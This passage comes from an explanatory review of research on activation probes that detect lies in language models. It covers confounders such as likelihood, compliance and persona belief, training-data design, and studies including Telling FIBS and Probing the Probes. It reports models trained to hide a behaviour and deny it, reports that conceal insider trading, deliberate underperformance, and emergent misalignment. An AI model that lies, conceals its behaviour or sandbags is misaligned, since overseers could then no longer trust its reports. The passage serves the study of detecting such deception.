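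In these examples, the true answer disobeys the instruction, and it received less than 1% of the probability that the model gave to the two answers. A probe that relied on likelihood or compliance would get every forced-opposite question wrong.

The new probe scored 0.976 under the shared persona and 1.000 on all three tests. It reads the activation at the marker that ends the model's turn, and the researchers measured the effect of each change in its design:

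| Version of the probe on Llama | Shared persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Statements as plain text, read at the last word | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the end-of-turn marker instead | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements placed in a chat | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Forced-opposite questions added | 0.975 | 1.000 |

The added questions account for almost all of the improvement on compliance, but most of the improvement under the shared persona came from reading the activation at a different token. The training text seems to matter more on Gemma 4, where the chat version scored 0.215 under the shared persona and the new probe scored 0.988. Across the three models, only the new probe always scored at least 0.900 on the persona answers, although DolusChat scored higher on Gemma 3 under the shared persona (0.934 versus 0.900).

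### Sixteen kinds of answer

Truth, likelihood, compliance and persona belief are four yes-or-no properties, so there are 16 possible kinds of answer. The table shows which kinds each training set contains. "Likelier" means likelier than the alternative answer after the same prompt. If the prompt sets no persona, the persona is the assistant, whose beliefs are true.

| Likelier | Complies | Fits persona's belief | True answers | False answers |
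|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Statements, instruction pairs, elicited lies, contradictions | None (shared-persona test) |
| Yes | Yes | No | None | Forced-opposite, elicited lies |
| Yes | No | Yes | None | None |
| Yes | No | No | None | Some negated statements |
| No | Yes | Yes | Some negated statements | None |
| No | Yes | No | None | None |
| No | No | Yes | Forced-opposite, instruction pairs | None |
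| No | No | No | None (shared-persona test) | Statements, contradictions |

"Statements" are the chat statements used to train Marks/Bürger Lie and the new probe. "Instruction pairs" are the training sets of the two RepE probes, and "elicited lies" are the training sets of DYL and Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay. "Contradictions" covers DolusChat and the two probes built from a single question. Marks/Bürger Truth is not in the table because its plain statements follow no instruction. The researchers measured likelihood for the forced-opposite questions, but most of the other placements are inferences from how each set was written. The inference is weak for negated statements because a model may still predict "Russia" after "Krasnodar is not in".

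Both classes in the instruction pairs consist of true statements, and only the preceding instruction differs. A true statement after a dishonest instruction is labeled "dishonest", but a true answer to a forced-opposite question is labeled "honest" even though it belongs to the same cell (true statement, dishonest instruction). This explains why both RepE probes scored so badly on the compliance test, where the true answers are also in that cell.

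A factorial design would fill all 16 cells, but an auditor who wants only a good readout of truth may not need that. Apart from the negated statements, likelihood and compliance always agree with each other in the new probe's training set. Let the probe's score be

t·T + l·L + c·C

where T, L and C are 1 if the answer is true, likelier and compliant, and 0 otherwise. For an ordinary statement, the true answer's score exceeds the false one's by t + (l + c). For a forced-opposite question, it does so by t − (l + c). Both differences are positive if t is larger than the size of l + c, so the training examples constrain only the sum of l and c. For instance, l = 3 and c = −3 would fit as well as l = c = 0.

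Weights such as l = 3 and c = −3 are harmless as long as likelihood and compliance match, because their contributions cancel. If the two differ, a penalty on large weights helps by favouring l = c = 0, provided that the concepts have perpendicular directions in the activations. The truth readout then stays correct even though no example separated the two unwanted concepts.

The same reasoning is less reassuring about persona belief, because persona belief agrees with truth in every cell that the new training set fills. The examples therefore require only that t + p be positive, where p is the weight on persona belief. If the two concepts had equally strong, perpendicular directions, the penalty would split the weight equally between them. Truth and persona belief would then cancel under the shared persona, leaving the probe at chance. The probe scored 0.976, so this did not happen, although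 the training examples did not rule it out. Perhaps a model that plays no persona has no separate representation of what the persona believes.

### A probe that passed every test and still failed

On Gemma 4, DYL scored 1.000 on the likelihood and persona-belief tests and 0.990 on compliance, but only 0.171 under the shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that further confounders probably remain. One may be whether an answer is in character. Nora's false belief is only described, so the model can ignore it when replying, whereas the model is playing the conspiracy theorist.

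The result doesn't strictly require an unlisted confounder, however. Each test spares at least one of the concepts that the shared persona reverses, so a probe can withstand each test and still fail when all three concepts run against truth together. Suppose a probe gives truth a weight of 5, likelihood 1, compliance 2 and persona belief 3, and that the false answer is the likelier one in every test. The true answer's score minus the false answer's is then:

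| Test | Truth | Likelihood | Compliance | Persona belief | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +5 | −1 | 0 | +3 | +7 |
| Compliance | +5 | −1 | −2 | +3 | +5 |
| Persona belief | +5 | −1 | 0 | −3 | +1 |
| Shared persona | +5 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 |

An auditor could distinguish these explanations by telling the model to reply with Nora's value for 7 × 6. The true answer, 42, would be an unlikely reply that violated the instruction and contradicted Nora's belief, but the prompt would contain no conspiracy theorist or other anti-factual role. If DYL still ranked 42 above 13, its failure on those roles would have to come from something else about them.

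Many confounders are possible. Al Zami and colleagues cite earlier findings that probes had tracked negation, the probability of the text, deception-related scenarios and style. Probes also perform worse when their training text comes from a source other than the model under study. An auditor can vary truth independently of each of these factors, but only after identifying the factor.

### Broader training data

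*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used varied training data as well as controls for specific shortcuts. The training set has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, and half of the conversations contain a falsehood. Most have an honest or deceptive answer, then a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", then an honest or deceptive reply. All four combinations occur. DYL's training data have only three, because Cooney and colleagues discarded examples in which an honest model falsely confesses to lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues also controlled for length and number of messages. Where a model had written its own lies, they added text from elsewhere so that a probe could not use the source as a shortcut.

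This approach worked in a setting where earlier probes had done poorly. Cooney and colleagues trained models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. DYL's median balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.81 on lies that models were prompted to tell to 0.65 on these trained lies. In the same kind of setting, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that deny having the same goal, one truthfully and one falsely. Their most complex probe, a small transformer that reads several layers and tokens, distinguished the denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The two models were trained differently, so they may differ in more than whether the denial is true. The probe also differs from DYL in its data and design, so the result doesn't show how much the varied data contributed.

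*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that training prompts matter. The researchers trained 2,000 probes, varying the pair of honest and deceptive system prompts, the facts, the layers and the tokens. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. On one set of lies told under pressure, the usual pair gave an AUROC of 0.374, while a pair about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. The researchers recommend matching the probe to the kind of deception an organisation is worried about. Choosing the best pair for each of ten datasets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they chose those pairs after seeing the test results. A single pair chosen beforehand reached only 0.721.

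### Selecting directions, adding negatives and training the wrong probe

Whitening changes how much each direction in the activations influences a probe. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, instead discard most directions. They found the 100 directions of greatest variance in the training activations, then searched for a small subset on which a probe would transfer to a new dataset. Between 8 and 15 directions were enough to come close to a probe trained on the new dataset itself. This search used labels from the new dataset, so they also had a language model choose directions by reading the texts at each extreme and judging which contrasts would generalise:

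| New dataset | All directions | Chosen by a language model | Chosen with labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that conceal insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

The study covers one small model and one training set. Like whitening, the method fails if truth and a confounder never vary separately in the training text.

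An auditor may have only a few examples of deception but thousands of ordinary answers. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples and either the same number of negatives or many more. For their five best probes, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam emails and 0.055 on a test of honesty. When the spam probes were tested on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by only 0.012, and at a false-positive rate of 1% the probes caught slightly fewer spam messages. Extra negatives can train a probe to ignore a confounder only if some of them contain it. For example, adding a thousand honest answers that all follow instructions won't train a probe to distinguish disobedience from deception.

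Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how accurate a probe can be using confounders alone. For the concept "horse", they trained a probe on an image model's activations, collected images without horses that it wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples. Across 148 concepts, these deliberately misaligned probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, which suggests that the ordinary probes also relied heavily on things that tend to accompany the concept. An auditor could use the same procedure to measure how much of a lie detector's accuracy depends on having any lies in its training data.

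### Whose truth?

All the role-play scores depend on how one defines a lie. A common definition is a statement the speaker believes to be false. Von Klinski and colleagues measure belief by what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, so they count a false answer from a model playing a conspiracy theorist as a lie, even if the answer is sincere in character. They give the practical reason that users receive the same misinformation either way. Cooney and colleagues warn that a model may sincerely adopt a false belief during role-play, in which case its answer would not be a lie under the common definition.

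Labels based on the persona's belief would turn DYL's failure into a partial success. The shared persona always believes the opposite of the truth, so Jayabahu's identity applies. As a detector of whether the persona believes its answer, DYL scores 1 − 0.328 = 0.672 on Llama and 0.829 on Gemma 4. A conspiracy theorist who says that the Moon landing was real could truthfully answer yes when then asked "Did you lie?" Prompts that reverse the correlation can show which belief a probe tracks, but the auditor has to decide which belief the probe should track.

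There is some evidence that the assistant's belief persists while a model plays a role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested statements that varied both in whether they are true today and in whether a historical figure would have believed them. For example, "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is false, but Darwin would have believed it. They measured truth on a scale where a model's average false statement scores 0 and its average true one scores 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the score of such statements by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14% of the time when challenged. More intensive character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended the statements 62% of the time.

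Sturgeon and colleagues found a larger shift in models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, causes broadly harmful behaviour. Probe scores for falsehoods that deny or endorse historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time. Its default belief had apparently changed along with its behaviour. However, Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may detect coherence or likelihood instead of belief. They also put the statements in the user's message, so the model did not make the claims itself.

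Fictional personas make choosing labels even harder. Von Klinski and colleagues asked models playing a wizard from the Harry Potter books whether a winged horse is a living animal. The answer "yes" is true in the wizard's world but false in the real one. On all three models, the new probe did worst on a fictional persona, and for the wizard on Gemma 3 its AUROC under the shared persona was only 0.693. The researchers suggest that models learn so much about these fictional worlds that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world.
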